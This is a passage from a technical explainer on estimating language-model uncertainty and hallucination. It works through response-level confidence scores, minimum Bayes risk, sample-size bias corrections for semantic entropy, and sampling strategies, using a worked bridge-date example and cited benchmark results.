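C_Deg(x, sⱼ) = Dⱼⱼ/M

In the bridge example, C_Deg is 0.6 for each response of 1931, 0.3 for each response of 1932 and 0.1 for the response of 1937. With all-or-nothing similarity, C_Deg is the share of sampled responses that give the same answer, so choosing the response with the highest C_Deg always gives the same result as a majority vote. Each response matches itself, so even one that resembles no other scores 1/M.

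Partial similarity can change which response is chosen. Suppose four of ten responses say 1937, three say 1931 and three say 1932. A vote picks 1937. But if 1931 and 1932 have a similarity of 0.5 and neither resembles 1937, each response that says 1931 or 1932 scores (3 + 3 × 0.5)/10 = 0.45, while each that says 1937 scores only 0.4. The two neighbouring years raise each other's scores, which helps only if being a year out is a small mistake.

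C_Deg has a simple relation to U_Deg, the average distance between two responses. From the definition of U_Deg,

U_Deg = trace(M·I − D)/M² = (M² − Σ Dⱼⱼ)/M² = 1 − (1/M) Σ C_Deg(x, sⱼ)

so U_Deg is 1 minus the average C_Deg. For the bridge, the average is (6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3 + 0.1)/10 = 0.46, and 1 − 0.46 = 0.54.

Averaging discards the information needed to choose a response, and it can also hide how good the best response is. Ten answers split 5 and 5 have a U_Deg of 0.50, and ten answers split 7, 1, 1 and 1 have almost the same U_Deg, 0.48. But the best C_Deg is 0.5 in the first set, where two answers tie, and 0.7 in the second, where one answer clearly leads.

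### Minimum Bayes risk

Decision theory offers a more general way to choose. Let r(s, s′) be the loss from returning s when the correct response is s′. Nobody knows the correct response, so treat the model's distribution as the best available guess about it. The Bayes risk of s is its expected loss under that distribution, and averaging over the sample estimates it:

R(s | x) ≈ (1/M) Σ r(s, sⱼ)

Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the response with the lowest R. If the loss is 1 minus similarity, then R = 1 − C_Deg, and the method returns the response with the highest C_Deg. If the loss is 1 for a different meaning and 0 for the same one, it is a majority vote over meaning clusters. Other losses can give other answers, even for the same ten responses:

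| Loss | Risk of 1931 | Risk of 1932 | Risk of 1937 | Response returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the year differs, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1931 |
| Error in years | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 1931 |
| Squared error in years | 3.9 | 3.1 | 29.1 | 1932 |

Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, so the single answer of 1937 shifts the choice towards it. Anyone who picks a similarity measure also implicitly picks a loss.

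The lowest risk can also serve as an uncertainty score. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) defines a model's uncertainty about a prompt as the smallest expected loss of any candidate response. In the bridge example, this is 0.4 under the all-or-nothing loss. The uncertainty equals the variance if the loss is squared error and the answer can be any number, and it equals the entropy if the loss is logarithmic and the answer is a whole distribution.

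Wang and Holmes also explain that U_Deg corresponds to the expected loss of a system that returns one random sample. For the bridge set, the appropriate figure is therefore 0.54 if the system returns the first response and 0.4 if it returns the best-supported one. They conclude that the uncertainty measure should match the way the system chooses its output.

Their framework also deals with a weakness of two-way entailment. If a model gives the same answer every time but supports it with different facts, few of its responses will entail one another, so semantic entropy will be high even though the answer never changes. A similarity measure that compares only what the user cares about, here the answer, will give a low risk. Someone still has to supply that measure, and the risk is still calculated from the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. For example, if the bridge opened in 1937,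 returning 1931 has an expected loss of 0.4 but an actual loss of 1. Wang and Holmes accept that their measure of uncertainty may do worse than cruder ones when a model's probabilities are badly wrong.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, tested how well the risk of the returned response predicts its quality. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on question answering, translation and summarisation. Their measure is the area under a rejection curve, up to the point where half the responses are rejected, rescaled so that random rejection scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When the system returned the minimum-risk response, that response's risk predicted quality better than the average distance over the whole set in all nine combinations of model and task. On question answering, the scores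 were 0.504 against 0.478 for Llama 3.1, 0.518 against 0.471 for Mistral and 0.538 against 0.499 for Falcon 3.

The advantage was less reliable when the system returned a greedy response, built by taking the most likely token at every step. The response's own risk still did better on questions and translations, but it did worse on summaries for two of the three models. For Llama, it scored 0.024 on summaries, barely better than chance.

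Vashurin and colleagues then multiply the risk by a second number, such as the negative log-probability of the response, in a family of scores called CoCoA, which improved most of their results. But the product is 0 whenever either factor is 0, so ten identical answers get an uncertainty of 0 even if the model gave each of them a low probability. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, suggest taking the larger of the two factors instead. In their tests of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the product had a slightly higher AUROC than probability alone on two question sets and the same on a third. On GSM8K it was clearly worse, at 0.786 against 0.838.

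### Distance from the centre

Lin and colleagues' second confidence score, *eccentricity*, gives each response a position and measures how far it lies from the middle of the set. The positions come from the normalised Laplacian, L, of the similarity network. Take the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per response, and the k entries for response j are its coordinates, vⱼ. If v̄ is the average of all M positions,

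C_Ecc(x, sⱼ) = −‖vⱼ − v̄‖

The minus sign makes central responses score highest.

The all-or-nothing bridge network has three eigenvalues of 0, one for each year, so k = 3 is the natural choice. Each of the three eigenvectors then covers one year. If n of the M responses give the same answer, each of them has a single non-zero coordinate, 1/√n, and lies √(1/n − 1/M) from the centre. This gives a C_Ecc of −0.26 for 1931, −0.48 for 1932 and −0.95 for 1937, which ranks the years in the same order as C_Deg.

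The matching set-level score, U_Ecc, is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. In the all-or-nothing case it equals √(k − 1), or 1.41 for the bridge, so like NumSet it depends only on the number of meanings. C_Ecc also depends on how the responses divide among those meanings. With partial similarity, the eigenvalues are no longer all zeros and ones, so someone has to choose how many eigenvectors to keep, and that choice affects the scores.

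### Semantic density

C_Deg uses only the text of the responses. Qiu and Miikkulainen use the model's probabilities too, when they are available. They adapt kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate how thickly data points lie around a given spot: each data point contributes an amount that shrinks with its distance. Their *semantic density* for a response s is

SD(s | x) = Σ p(sᵢ | x) K(s, sᵢ) / Σ p(sᵢ | x)

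Both sums run over the distinct responses in the sample. K is 1 minus the squared distance between two responses in an idealised space of meanings. The distance is 0 for equivalent responses, √2/2 for irrelevant ones and 1 for contradictory ones, so K is 1, 1/2 and 0 respectively. In practice, an NLI model compares the responses.

Drawing the same response twice adds no information, because the probabilities already show how common each response is. Qiu and Miikkulainen therefore remove duplicates and generate the responses with diverse beam search, which looks for likely responses that differ from one another. In the bridge example, three responses are enough. Because their years contradict one another, their semantic densities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same values as C_Deg but without the sampling error.

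They note that in practice one would usually replace each probability with its length-normalised version, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This can bring the scores much closer together. If the three bridge answers were ten-token sentences with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the normalised values would be 0.95, 0.89 and 0.79, and the semantic densities would be 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The ranking would stay the same, but the model's clear preference for 1931 would almost disappear.

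Because irrelevant responses get a value of 1/2, an evasive reply can also score higher than every real answer. Suppose the model gives 1931, 1932 and 1937 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and with probability 0.1 replies that the bridge is very beautiful. That reply is irrelevant to each year but contradicts none of them, so its semantic density is 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55, while 1931 gets only 0.4 + 0.1/2 = 0.45. A response that is irrelevant to all the others always scores above 0.5, while the real answers can all score lower if the model splits its probability among them. A system that uses this score to choose a response should remove non-answers first.

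Qiu and Miikkulainen compared semantic density with six other methods on seven models and four question-answering sets, and reported that it performed significantly better in all cases. But it can't be used with services that return only text.

### Geometric Suspicion

Phillips and colleagues return to text alone and combine three measures of how untypical a response is. They work with the same embeddings and archetypes as their set-level score, Geometric Volume. For each response they compute:

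- *Local sparsity*, the average squared distance to its k nearest neighbours. It is high for a response with nothing similar nearby, much as C_Deg is low for one.
- *Distance from consensus*, the distance to the average of all the embeddings. This is close to eccentricity, but it uses the embeddings directly.
- *Usage rarity*, Σ Aᵢₖ(1 − āₖ), summed over the archetypes. Aᵢₖ is the weight of archetype k in the reconstruction of response i, and āₖ is its average weight across the set. The measure is high for a response that depends on an archetype the other responses hardly use.

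These three numbers have different scales, so the researchers convert each to a rank. If T is one of the measures and n is the number of responses,

p_T(rᵢ) = (1 + the number of responses j with T(rⱼ) ≥ T(rᵢ))/(n + 1)

A low p_T means that few responses are as extreme as this one. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values, combines the three:

S(rᵢ) = −2 Σ log p_T(rᵢ)

S is the *Geometric Suspicion* of the response, and the system returns the response with the lowest S. For the bridge, suppose that the encoder places the three years one unit apart, with an archetype on each, and use the two nearest neighbours:

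| | 1931 | 1932 | 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sparsity | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance from consensus | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Usage rarity | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The three p-values | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 |
| Geometric Suspicion | 0 | 3.15 | 10.23 |

Here the extra calculation picks the same answer as a vote would. Phillips and colleagues designed it for less clear-cut sets. In one of their TriviaQA examples, the responses form several tight groups, including "Indonesia", "not specified" and "unknown entity". Local sparsity is low in every group, so it can't be used to choose between them. A few stray wrong answers, such as "Brazil" and "Pakistan", are also countries, so they pull the consensus point towards "Indonesia", which is correct. The same effect could presumably favour a wrong country just as easily if the correct reply were that the question doesn't specify one.

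The p-values support only a ranking of the responses, not a statistical test. Phillips and colleagues prove that if the order of the responses carries no information, the probability that a given response has a suspicion of at least s is no more than 3e^(−s/6). This bound holds even though the three measures overlap. In a set of 20, the lowest possible p-value is 2/21, because each response counts itself. The bound for a response that is the most extreme on all three measures is then 3 × 2/21 = 0.29, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. The condition about order holds for any independent draws from one model, whether they are right or wrong. A low p-value therefore shows that a response is unusual in its set, but concluding that it is wrong requires a further assumption.

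### Does scoring each response help?

In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared set-level and response-level scores on four models that are now several generations old: LLaMA, LLaMA 2, OPT and GPT-3.5. They drew 20 responses to each question from TriviaQA, CoQA and Natural Questions. They then tested how well U(x) predicted the share of the 20 responses that were right, and how well C(x, s) predicted whether each individual response was right.

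Response-level scores generally did better than question-level scores, but usually only slightly and not in every case. For LLaMA 2, the degree-based AUARC rose from 0.634 with U_Deg to 0.636 with C_Deg on Natural Questions, but fell from 0.902 to 0.898 on CoQA. The highest possible AUARC, which a perfect ranking would achieve, rose much more in some cases. On Natural Questions, it rose from 0.477 to 0.577 for LLaMA and from 0.233 to 0.297 for OPT. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, it rose only from 0.991 to 0.992, because the model was right 87% of the time and a perfect ranking of questions already left little room for improvement.

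AUARC pools responses to many questions, so a good score may mostly reflect which questions are easy. A more direct test is to return the chosen response and count the errors. Vashurin and colleagues did this with three models on seven datasets. The minimum-risk response was better on average than a random sample in all 21 combinations. But it beat the greedy response, which takes one run of the model, in only three combinations and tied with it in one.

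On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy was 23% for a random sample, 35% for the minimum-risk sample and 55% for the greedy response. PaLM gained from voting on the same benchmark, and a difference in what the two methods compare helps explain the contrast. Self-consistency compares final answers, whereas Vashurin and colleagues used a general model of sentence similarity, on which two long solutions with different final numbers may score as very similar. They acknowledge that such measures can miss subtle errors in precise reasoning. The samples were also poor, since drawing at temperature 1 more than halved Llama's accuracy.

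Phillips and colleagues ran a best-of-20 test with four models. For each question, they replaced the default low-temperature answer with the least suspicious of 20 samples, then measured how much the hallucination rate (the share of questions answered wrongly) fell. The table shows the drop in percentage points, first for Geometric Suspicion and then for C_Deg. K-QA and MedicalQA are sets of medical questions, and ScienceQA tests scientific reasoning.

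| Model | TriviaQA | ScienceQA | MedicalQA | K-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.9 / 7.7 | 6.2 / 5.7 | 8.9 / 7.0 | 15.3 / 15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.0 / 5.7 | 2.8 / 4.5 | 8.8 / 8.7 | 31.3 / 32.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.5 / −0.7 | 3.7 / 3.7 | 8.0 / 7.5 | 19.0 / 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 / 4.5 | 8.0 / 7.0 | 5.2 / 4.0 | 15.3 / 12.3 |

Geometric Suspicion reduced errors in 15 of the 16 combinations, with by far the largest gains on K-QA. Its average reduction was 9.2 points, only slightly better than the 8.8 points for C_Deg, and most of the differences between the two are within the variation from one run to the next. Eccentricity reduced errors by an average of 3.1 points but increased them in five combinations. Someone who wants a simple selection rule loses little by using average similarity.

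All these figures come from questions whose 20 samples included both right and wrong answers. Phillips and colleagues excluded the others because the choice of sample makes no difference to them, so the effect on a full question set would be smaller. If 30% of questions had mixed samples, a reduction of 10 points on those would become 3 points overall. The marking is also imperfect. The researchers marked short answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, which can reject a correct paraphrase, and used a language model to judge the longer medical ones.

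The exception is Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where Geometric Suspicion raised the error rate by 0.5 points, C_Deg by 0.7 and eccentricity by 9.2. To find out why, Phillips and colleagues took the questions that each model's default answer got wrong and calculated the median share of sampled answers that were right. Across models and datasets, selection reduced errors more when this share was larger. Qwen3-8B's samples on TriviaQA included very few right answers to choose from, because the model was often confidently wrong.

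Some of this relationship would appear even if the system chose at random. When the default answer is wrong, a random sample corrects it with a probability equal to the share of right answers. Scores that reward agreement raise that probability when most samples agree on the right answer and lower it when most agree on a wrong one. If 14 of 20 samples agree on the right answer, a random pick is right 70% of the time, while the answer with the highest C_Deg is always right. If two are right and the other 18 agree on a wrong answer, a random pick is right 10% of the time, but choosing by C_Deg always gives the wrong answer, because it scores 0.9 and the right one scores 0.1.

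Re-ranking methods that look only for agreement cannot work in such cases. Phillips and colleagues conclude that no re-ranking method can, but their filter guaranteed at least one right answer in every set, so a system that checked the candidates another way, such as by looking them up or redoing a calculation, might still find one.

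## How many samples does the set-level estimate need?

Many studies draw ten samples per question, largely because each sample requires a full run of the model. Ten samples are often enough to tell which of two questions a model is less sure about. They give a much poorer estimate of the entropy itself, and that estimate is usually too low.

### Why a small set looks too certain

Suppose that a model's true probabilities for the three bridge years are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that its true semantic entropy is 0.898 nats. Three samples all give the same year with probability 0.6³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³ = 0.244. Nearly a quarter of the time, then, discrete semantic entropy is 0 and the model looks perfectly certain. Larger sets make this rarer, but even with ten samples the average estimate is too low:

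| Samples | Chance that all agree | Average discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.4% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.78 |

Part of the shortfall comes from meanings that don't appear in the sample. Ten samples miss 1937 about 35% of the time, and a missing meaning adds nothing to the estimated entropy. But the average estimate would be too low even if every meaning always appeared. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, its entropy is 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes. A 5–5 split gives this value and every other split gives less, so the average over many sets of ten is below 0.693.

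Discrete semantic entropy also can't exceed log M, because M samples contain at most M meanings. This limit is 1.10 nats for three samples and 2.30 for ten. A model that guesses a birthday evenly among all 365 dates has a true entropy of 5.90, and one that guesses evenly among ten dates has a true entropy of 2.30. With ten samples, their average estimates are 2.29 and 1.77, so a true difference of 3.60 nats shrinks to about 0.52.

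When M is large compared with the number of possible meanings, K, a short calculation gives the size of the shortfall. The sample share of a meaning with probability p varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/M. The function −p log p has second derivative −1/p, so this variation lowers its average by about half of 1/p times the variance, or (1 − p)/(2M). The probabilities add up to 1, so summing over the K meanings gives

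average of DSE(x) ≈ SE(x) − (K − 1)/(2M)

In the bridge example with ten samples, the formula predicts a shortfall of 0.10, and the exact figure is 0.11. The formula is much less accurate when K is larger than M. For 50 equally likely meanings and ten samples, it predicts a shortfall of 2.45, but the true value is 1.73. We also can't simply add the predicted shortfall back to the estimate, because K is usually unknown. Still, the formula shows that doubling the number of samples roughly halves the bias, and that the bias is largest for questions with many possible answers.

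Using token probabilities doesn't remove the problem. OATML's estimator rescales the probabilities of the sampled clusters so that they add up to 1, which leaves no probability for clusters that weren't sampled. If only 1931 and 1932 appear, their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.67 and 0.33, and the entropy is 0.64. McCabe and colleagues found that this estimator underestimates entropy in much the same way as the discrete version, and that the two assign nearly identical shares to the clusters on average. Probabilities did help when a sample contained, by chance, too many responses with a very rare meaning.

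### Estimating what has not appeared

The *missing mass* is the total probability of the meanings that the model could produce but that have not appeared in the sample. It is also the chance that the next response will say something new. The Good–Turing estimate of it needs only f₁, the number of meanings seen exactly once:

missing mass ≈ f₁/M

We can see why by setting aside one of the M responses at random. Its meaning is absent from the other M − 1 responses only if it occurs once in the whole sample, and the chance of picking such a response is f₁/M. In the 6–3–1 bridge sample, only 1937 occurs once, so the estimate is 0.1. McCabe and Huang (2026) point out in *SENECA* that the estimate is exactly right on average for a sample of M − 1, so for a sample of M it is off by at most 1/M on average.

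Ecologists have the same problem when they measure the diversity of species from a small catch. One of their solutions, the Chao–Shen estimator, makes two changes to discrete semantic entropy. It multiplies each share p̂ᵢ by the estimated coverage, which is 1 minus the missing mass, to make room for the unseen meanings. It then divides each term by the probability that a meaning of that size would appear in M samples at all:

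H_CS = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ / (1 − (1 − qᵢ)^M), where qᵢ = (1 − f₁/M)p̂ᵢ

The division makes each rare meaning in the sample stand in for others like it that the sample missed. For the bridge, the steps are:

| Year | Share | Scaled share q | −q log q | Chance of appearing in ten | Corrected term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.333 | 0.9996 | 0.333 |
| 1932 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.354 | 0.957 | 0.369 |
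| 1937 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.217 | 0.611 | 0.355 |

The total is 1.06, up from 0.898. If the model can give only these three years, 0.898 was already right and the corrected estimate is too high, but someone who has only the ten answers can't know that. The correction tends to reduce the error over many questions, but it makes some individual estimates worse.

The Chao–Shen correction adds the most error when a very rare answer turns up early. Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, for an entropy of 0.056. About one in eleven sets of ten responses will contain the rare answer exactly once. For those sets, discrete semantic entropy is 0.325, which is already far too high, and the Chao–Shen estimate is 0.53.

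Chao–Shen is also undefined if all M responses differ, because the estimated coverage is then 0 and the formula divides 0 by 0. McCabe and colleagues avoid this with a "hybrid" correction. They convert the Good–Turing estimate into an estimated number of meanings, kM/(M − f₁), where k is the number seen. For the bridge this is 3 × 10/9 = 3.33. They compare it with U_EigV, the count of meanings that accounts for partial similarity, and keep the larger of the two. Dividing k by the result gives the coverage for the Chao–Shen formula. If all the responses differ, they use U_EigV alone. But U_EigV can't exceed M, so the hybrid estimate for ten completely different answers is at most ten meanings, even though unseen meanings are most likely in this case.

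SENECA, the estimator that McCabe and Huang propose, uses the counts of all the meanings, whereas Good–Turing uses only those seen once. If the meanings have probabilities pᵢ, each is absent from M samples with probability (1 − pᵢ)^M, so the missing mass averages Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^M. SENECA starts from a trial value m for the missing mass. It scales the observed shares by 1 − m and divides m equally among ν unseen meanings. This trial distribution has an average missing mass of its own, and the method looks for the m at which the two agree:

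m = Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^M + m(1 − m/ν)^M, where qᵢ = (1 − m)p̂ᵢ

McCabe and Huang prove that, for a suitable range of ν, exactly one m satisfies this equation. For the bridge sample, m is 0.08 if there is one unseen meaning and 0.17 if there are five. Putting 0.08 into the Chao–Shen formula in place of f₁/M gives an entropy of 1.05. Finding ν requires a separate estimate of the number of possible meanings, which is hard to make from ten samples.

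Chao–Shen and SENECA both leave the entropy of a unanimous set at 0, whether it contains three responses of "1931" or ten. The hybrid can give such a set a positive score, but only if the responses differ enough to raise U_EigV above 1 while still sharing a cluster.

### How large the errors are

McCabe and colleagues measured these errors on five open models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters. The true entropy of a real model is unknown, so they used OATML's estimator with 100 samples as the reference. They then calculated the average squared difference between this reference and an estimate from ten samples. HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 are sets of general questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical ones. The researchers made POTATO themselves, from 131 questions with several acceptable answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven. The table averages their results over the five models:

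| Dataset | Discrete semantic entropy | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for every model on every dataset, but the errors are large even after correction. Taking square roots, the typical error on BioASQ falls from 1.3 nats to 0.9, while the highest possible uncorrected score from ten samples is 2.3. The reference is probably a little low too, because even 100 samples miss some meanings, so the uncorrected scores may be further from the true values than the table shows.

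Simulations avoid this difficulty because the researcher chooses the true distribution. McCabe and Huang drew ten samples from each of 72 artificial distributions with between 2 and 50 meanings, and repeated this 1,000 times. When there were more than ten meanings, the root-mean-square error averaged 1.18 nats for the uncorrected estimate, 0.69 for Chao–Shen and 0.52 for SENECA. With ten meanings or fewer, the errors were much closer together, about 0.35, 0.29 and 0.28. So the choice of correction matters mainly when the sample is too small to contain every meaning.

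### Why ranking needs fewer samples

A score can flag the questions that a model is likely to get wrong as long as it ranks them above the others, even if it is a very inaccurate measurement. For example, suppose the model answers a question easier than the bridge question one way 95% of the time and another way 5% of the time. If we count a tie as half a success, estimates from three samples rank the bridge question above the easier one 81% of the time, although they underestimate the bridge question's entropy by 41% on average. The success rate is 91% with five samples and 98% with ten. Underestimation does limited damage to the ranking because it lowers both scores.

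Questions with similar entropies are harder to rank, and small sets of samples also produce many ties. Discrete semantic entropy can take only two values with two samples and three with three, but about forty with ten. Beyond some point, more samples only bring the estimate closer to the true entropy, and even the true entropy wouldn't give a perfect AUROC, because the model answers some low-entropy questions incorrectly.

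Experiments that varied the number of samples mostly agree with this. Lin and colleagues varied M for LLaMA on TriviaQA and found that three samples already made rejection much more useful than random rejection. Most of their scores improved as M grew, though NumSet, the plain count of meanings, seemed to get worse. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples on CoQA with three sizes of OPT and saw no significant gain beyond ten.

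Those results come from old models, and a newer model that rarely varies its answers may need more samples. It takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a 0.05-probability answer at least once. If such a rare answer is the only sign that the model is unsure, ten samples will often not include it.

More accurate entropy estimates aren't necessarily better at flagging wrong answers. McCabe and colleagues compared eleven scores on this task and worked out a range of plausible ranks for each. U_EigV and kernel language entropy ranked between first and third, the hybrid count of meanings between first and fourth, and the hybrid entropy fourth or fifth. Chao–Shen and uncorrected discrete semantic entropy were both in the bottom group, between seventh and eleventh, so Chao–Shen's more accurate estimates gave it no clear advantage.

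The plain count of meanings and the Good–Turing count were also in the bottom group, so replacing entropy with a count is not enough to do well. In an earlier test by Kuhn and colleagues, the plain count had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA, compared with 0.83 and 0.77 for semantic entropy. Both counts that did well use U_EigV, so their advantage may come from allowing for partial similarity. This lets them rank even questions whose responses all fall into one cluster.

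McCabe and Huang found the same pattern with five models and six datasets. SENECA, Chao–Shen and three other corrected estimators all had a higher overall AUROC than semantic entropy, with or without token probabilities. But the five AUROCs were within about 0.0006 of one another, even though some of the estimators were far more accurate than others in the simulations. U_EigV, which doesn't estimate entropy, had the highest overall AUROC. McCabe and Huang say that detecting errors is a ranking task and doesn't strictly test how well a method estimates entropy.

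The size of the error does matter once someone sets a fixed cut-off, because smaller sets give lower scores. A system that abstains above 1.2 nats might work with ten samples, but it would never abstain with three, because the highest possible score is then 1.10. Anyone who changes M therefore has to choose the cut-off again.

### Stopping when the estimate is good enough

All these methods use the same number of samples for every question. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, instead draw more samples for questions where the entropy estimate is still uncertain. They measure this uncertainty with Bayesian statistics.

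They start with a prior belief about the probabilities of the K meanings and update it with the sample. The belief takes the form of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. If meaning j has appeared cⱼ times, its parameter in the updated distribution is aⱼ = α + cⱼ, where α is a constant that sets the strength of the prior. With A as the sum of the parameters, the expected entropy is

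E[h] = ψ(A + 1) − Σ (aⱼ/A) ψ(aⱼ + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. With α = 1 and K = 3, the 6–3–1 bridge sample gives 0.91. Three identical responses give 0.73 and ten identical responses give 0.47, whereas discrete semantic entropy is 0 for both. The Bayesian estimate thus treats ten matching answers as better evidence of certainty than three.

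Ciosek and colleagues also use the probabilities of the sampled strings. A meaning must be at least as probable as all the distinct strings sampled for it combined, so they rule out any set of probabilities that breaks this condition. If the model wrote "1931" with probability 0.95, the other meanings share at most 0.05, so a single sample is enough to show that the entropy is probably low. In the bridge example, sampling each year once would give the entropy exactly, because 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 1. The condition is much weaker for full sentences, because the sampled strings are only a few of the many ways to express each meaning.

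Since K is unknown in practice, the system uses a separate set of training questions to estimate how common each value is. It then averages the expected entropy over the values of K that are still possible. The variance around this average combines the uncertainty about the entropy for each K with the differences between the estimates for different Ks. The system keeps drawing samples until this variance falls below a chosen limit, γ. A lower limit gives more precise estimates but requires more samples.

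In tests on three models (Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral Small) and four question sets, the method needed an average of 59% as many samples as OATML's method to reach the same AUROC. If OATML's method uses ten samples per question, this method would need about six.

The estimator also did better than discrete semantic entropy when every question got the same number of samples, particularly when that number was small. Over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, its AUROC averaged 0.749 with two samples, compared with 0.677 for discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, the averages were 0.781 and 0.765. Much of the advantage at two samples may come from breaking ties, since discrete semantic entropy can only separate pairs that match from pairs that don't.

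Ciosek and colleagues describe the condition on string probabilities as key to their results, so much of the benefit would be lost with a service that returns only text. The prior also requires responses to training questions up front. For each model and dataset, the experiments had 100 responses to each of 200 training questions, or 20,000 responses. If the prior needed all of these, saving about four samples per question would offset them after about 5,000 questions.

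The stopping rule is designed to estimate entropy precisely, which is more than a ranking requires. If the first four responses to a question all disagree, its entropy may be 2 or 5, but a system that abstains above 1 can already decide to abstain. A rule that stopped once the score was clearly on one side of the cut-off could presumably save more samples. It would need an estimate that accounts for the number of samples, as the Bayesian one does, because discrete semantic entropy would tend to make questions with fewer samples look more certain.

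### Choosing the temperature

In the bridge example, the entropy is 0.59 nats at T = 0.5, 0.90 at T = 1 and 1.04 at T = 2. At higher temperatures, fewer samples are needed to see alternative answers, but the answers get worse. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at an intermediate temperature, 0.5, on both TriviaQA and CoQA. At 1.5, many of the answers to CoQA questions were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and the model that grouped answers by meaning was right only 61% of the time, far less often than at lower temperatures.

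Later work mostly uses a temperature of 1, but no single value is best for every model and dataset. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, found that semantic entropy worked best for the model Falcon-40B at 0.6 on TriviaQA and at 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems. For the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct, the best temperature on TriviaQA was 1.0. Finding the best value requires labelled questions and a new search for each model and kind of question.

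They instead draw one response at each of five evenly spaced temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and apply any of the usual scores to the set. Despite what the method's name suggests, only the order of the temperatures is random, because five draws without replacement from five values always use all of them.

They compared the method's AUROC with that of the best fixed temperature, which they chose using the test questions. Averaged over models, datasets and scores, the method fell short by 3.77%. A fixed temperature that had worked well on other models and datasets fell short by 5.34%, and a randomly chosen one by 5.85%. The method beat the temperature chosen from other models and datasets in 63% of comparisons and the random one in 72%.

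Cecere and colleagues describe their results with mixed temperatures as statistically on a par with the best fixed temperature, but some of the gaps were sizeable. For semantic entropy with Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.754 with mixed temperatures and 0.824 at the best fixed temperature. Mixing temperatures is therefore a reasonable default when there are no labelled questions to use in searching for the best fixed temperature, which may give better results.

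In the mixture, the five responses come from five different distributions, so their spread doesn't estimate the entropy of any one of them. The corrections for missing mass no longer strictly apply either, because the Good–Turing argument assumes that all the samples come from the same distribution.

### Steering samples towards new meanings

Ordinary sampling often returns the same answer several times. Some methods deliberately look for different answers and correct for this with *importance sampling*, which gives each response a weight of p/q, where p is its probability under the model and q is its probability under the altered procedure. Suppose a procedure picks each of the three bridge years with probability 1/3, and three samples give one of each. Their weights are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Dividing each weight by the total gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which yield the correct entropy of 0.898.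 Without the weights, the estimate would be log 3, or 1.10.

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, steer the model towards responses with different meanings by changing single words. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the meaning, but replacing "proposed" with "introduced" does not. Starting from one full response, their method uses an NLI model to find the tokens that matter most to the meaning and the substitutes most likely to change it, favouring substitutes to which the language model gives a high probability. After a substitution, the language model regenerates only the text that follows, which saves some computation.

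Each new response differs from the first one by design, but two of them can still repeat each other. Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, compare each new response with all the earlier ones while the model is writing it. At every step, they lower the log-probability of each candidate token by

λ · max E(text so far, s), taken over the earlier responses s

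E is the average probability of entailment in the two directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The responses repeat one another if λ is too small and become incoherent if it is too large, so the method adjusts λ during sampling. NLI models normally compare complete sentences, so Park and Cho first train theirs briefly on sentences cut off at random points.

The importance weights can vary widely when the penalty is strong, which makes the estimate noisy. Park and Cho reduce the noise with a control variate, a second quantity that rises and falls with the estimate and whose average they can calculate. They use each response's log-probability, which they already need for the weights. They report that their method matched or beat the alternatives on four question-answering datasets and found more meanings with the same number of samples.

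Both methods need token probabilities to calculate the weights, so neither works with a service that returns only text. Steering also invalidates the Good–Turing estimate, because a procedure that avoids repetition will produce many meanings that appear only once.

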